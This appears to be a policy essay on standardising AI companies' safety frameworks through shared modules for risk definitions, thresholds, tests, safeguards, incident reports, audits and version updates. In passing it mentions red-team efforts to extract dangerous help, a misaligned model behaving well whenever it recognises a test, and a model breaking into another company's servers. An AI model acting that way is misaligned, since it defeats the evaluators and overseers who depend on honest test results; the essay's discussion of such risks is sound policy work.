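**Risk definitions** should be identical across companies. If one company counts serious injuries and another counts only deaths, they mean different things when they call a catastrophic risk low. The definition that three American states share would be a reasonable start, and companies could add other risks. The strongest objection is that a common definition forces a political choice on everyone, and that choice may be wrong. The states' definition covers single incidents, for example, so it misses harm that builds up through thousands of small crimes. Elected legislators should therefore write this module. Participants at the April meeting could not even agree on whether technical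 standards should include human rights requirements.

**Thresholds** should have a common minimum wherever a usable test exists, and companies could add stricter ones. If the common threshold is too high, every company may miss the same warning, whereas twelve separate thresholds would give the industry more chances to notice it. Encouraging companies to keep their own stricter thresholds would help, but the least careful companies would probably use only the minimum.

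**Tests** need a common core, because a shared threshold means little if one company gives its model ten attempts and another gives it a hundred. Companies would not all have to build their own software for this, and could use publicly available tools such as Project Moonshot, a free testing toolkit from Singapore that Tanner and colleagues describe. Companies may train their models to pass a known test, so an outside body could publish the procedure but keep the problems secret and replace them often. Companies should also run other tests, because a model can be dangerous in ways that the common test does not cover.

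**Safeguards** should mostly be left to each company. Developers are still learning what works, and an attacker who found a way around a uniform filter could use it against every model. But this freedom lets companies choose weak safeguards, and promises to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level do little to prevent that. A regulator could address this by requiring a common measurement. For example, an outside team might spend 200 hours trying to get dangerous help from each model, and each company would report how often the team succeeded. This would work less well for safeguards against a misaligned model, which might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

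Complete uniformity makes the most sense for incident reports. Serious incidents are rare, so regulators can learn more by pooling reports from all companies. Participants at the April meeting wanted shared terms that distinguish near misses from failures, which would be useful when a model breaks into another company's servers but nobody is hurt.

The main objection to uniform reports is that they can make careful companies look dangerous. Suppose one company monitors all its models' work and finds all ten of its near misses, while another monitors a fifth of its models' work and finds six of its 30 near misses. The second company appears safer because it reports fewer, which gives the first a reason to monitor less. Companies should therefore have to state on the common form how much activity they monitor, and regulators should not punish them for reporting near misses.

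Audits should answer the same questions about every company's shared modules. Otherwise one auditor might examine whether a test was good enough while another checked only that the company had run it. Singapore already matches companies with outside testers and has added a program to accredit the testers. With a common list of questions, auditors may just check paperwork and companies may prepare only for those questions, so auditors should also have the time and access to investigate whatever worries them, and should publish an opinion in their own words.

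### Updating the modules

A company that adopts a module also has to choose between adopting one version only and adopting that version "or any later version", as many authors do with the GPL. A later-version clause would let the module's steward replace an outdated test in all twelve frameworks at once. But companies would be accepting duties before seeing them, and California might be able to enforce some of those duties.

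A reasonable compromise would be to update tests and incident forms automatically, after a notice period, and let companies decide when to accept new definitions and thresholds. Tests go out of date quickly, while a change to a threshold can decide whether a company may release a model. If each framework listed the version of every module it used, just as SPDX identifiers specify license versions, it would be easy to see which companies had kept an old threshold.
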